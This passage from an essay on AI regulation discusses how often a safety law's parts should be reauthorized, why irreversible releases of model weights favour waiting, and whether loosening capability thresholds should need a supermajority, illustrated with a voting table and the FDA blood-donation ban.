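A trend is unlikely to continue unchanged for five years, but these rates may well be too low. METR found a doubling time of about four months in 2024 and early 2025, which would mean eightfold growth in a year.

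Reauthorizing the whole regime every year would keep legislators better informed, but it would also weaken the commitment, because a developer deciding whether to spend money on safeguards could reasonably gamble that the law would lapse before its model was ready. A two-year cycle would suit the United States somewhat better, since each newly elected House would vote on it once. But a test or threshold could be badly out of date by the second year, and the chance of an accidental lapse within ten years would still be almost one in four.

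A better design would review different parts of the law on different schedules. As in the sample mandate, experts would replace outdated tests and elected officials would restate the risk figures every year. If the officials failed to agree, the old figures would stay in force. The body's powers would need a new vote about every five years, or sooner if its work had moved well beyond what the legislature originally considered.

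The law should guarantee that this vote takes place, so that no single opponent can block it. It should also specify what happens if the legislature deadlocks. For example, existing capability lines could remain in force while the body loses the power to draw new ones. Legislators who wanted the body to keep up with new dangers would then have a reason to reach agreement, and its opponents could not remove every protection just by delaying.

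### Decisions that nobody can take back

Reversing the law does not always reverse its effects. Officials can lift a needless halt, but they can't undo an attack or recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once people have downloaded them.

This makes waiting more valuable than a simple comparison of losses implies. In an earlier example, releasing a model with an expected harm of $8 billion was better than halting it for good. But waiting would be better than releasing the weights immediately if officials could also hold the model for two months, at a cost of $2 billion, while further tests settled whether it was dangerous.

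If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model when problems appear. If withdrawal would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, the expected loss from an immediate release is only $0.8 billion, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". This value depends on learning something during the delay, so there is little reason to hold a model back if no further testing is planned.

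Irreversibility also affects how an override should work. The British 28-day rule lets the government act first and ask Parliament afterwards. That is acceptable when ministers stop a model that the experts have cleared, because the model can return if Parliament disagrees. But if ministers want to release weights that the experts would withhold, a vote four weeks later could not undo the release, so the legislature should vote first, as Kronick and colleagues propose for Canada's central bank.

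### Should loosening be harder than tightening?

A statute could go further and make relaxing any capability line harder than tightening it. Suppose each of nine committee members has a 70% chance of supporting a justified change and a 30% chance of supporting an unjustified one. If they decide independently, the number of votes required has these effects.

| Votes required | Justified changes that pass | Unjustified changes that pass |
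|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 2.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% |

Requiring seven votes to loosen a line would stop nearly all unjustified relaxations, but it would also stop more than half of the justified ones. The requirement may still be worthwhile if legislators consider an unjustified relaxation 100 times as bad as blocking a justified one. Industry pressure strengthens the case for it, because companies seeking a release usually have more money and better access to officials than the people the release would endanger.

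There are also good reasons to expect too much caution. Officials get more blame for disasters than for needless restrictions, so requiring a harder vote to loosen a line would add to their existing bias. It could also count the permanence of some harms twice, if the legislature's ratio for misses and false alarms already reflects it. A halt may cause irreversible harm too, such as the death of a patient waiting for a treatment. And a line can lose its purpose when defences improve or an equally capable model is freely available abroad.

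Rules made in fear can last for decades. In the 1980s, during the AIDS epidemic, the US Food and Drug Administration permanently barred men who had had sex with men since 1977 from giving blood. The ban was understandable at first, because doctors had no test for the virus. Blood banks began testing in 1985 and later used much more sensitive tests, but the agency did not end the lifetime ban until 2015. It moved to questions about individual risk in 2023. No supermajority rule caused this delay, and such a rule could make delays like it more common.

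The extra votes should therefore apply only to releases that nobody can undo. For models that a developer can withdraw, loosening a line could require the same majority as tightening it, and the looser line could perhaps apply first to a small group of vetted users. The body should also be able to tighten any line quickly, but each emergency restriction would end after a year unless a majority of the committee voted to keep it and published new reasons. That would put some of the burden of proof back on the people who want the restriction to continue.
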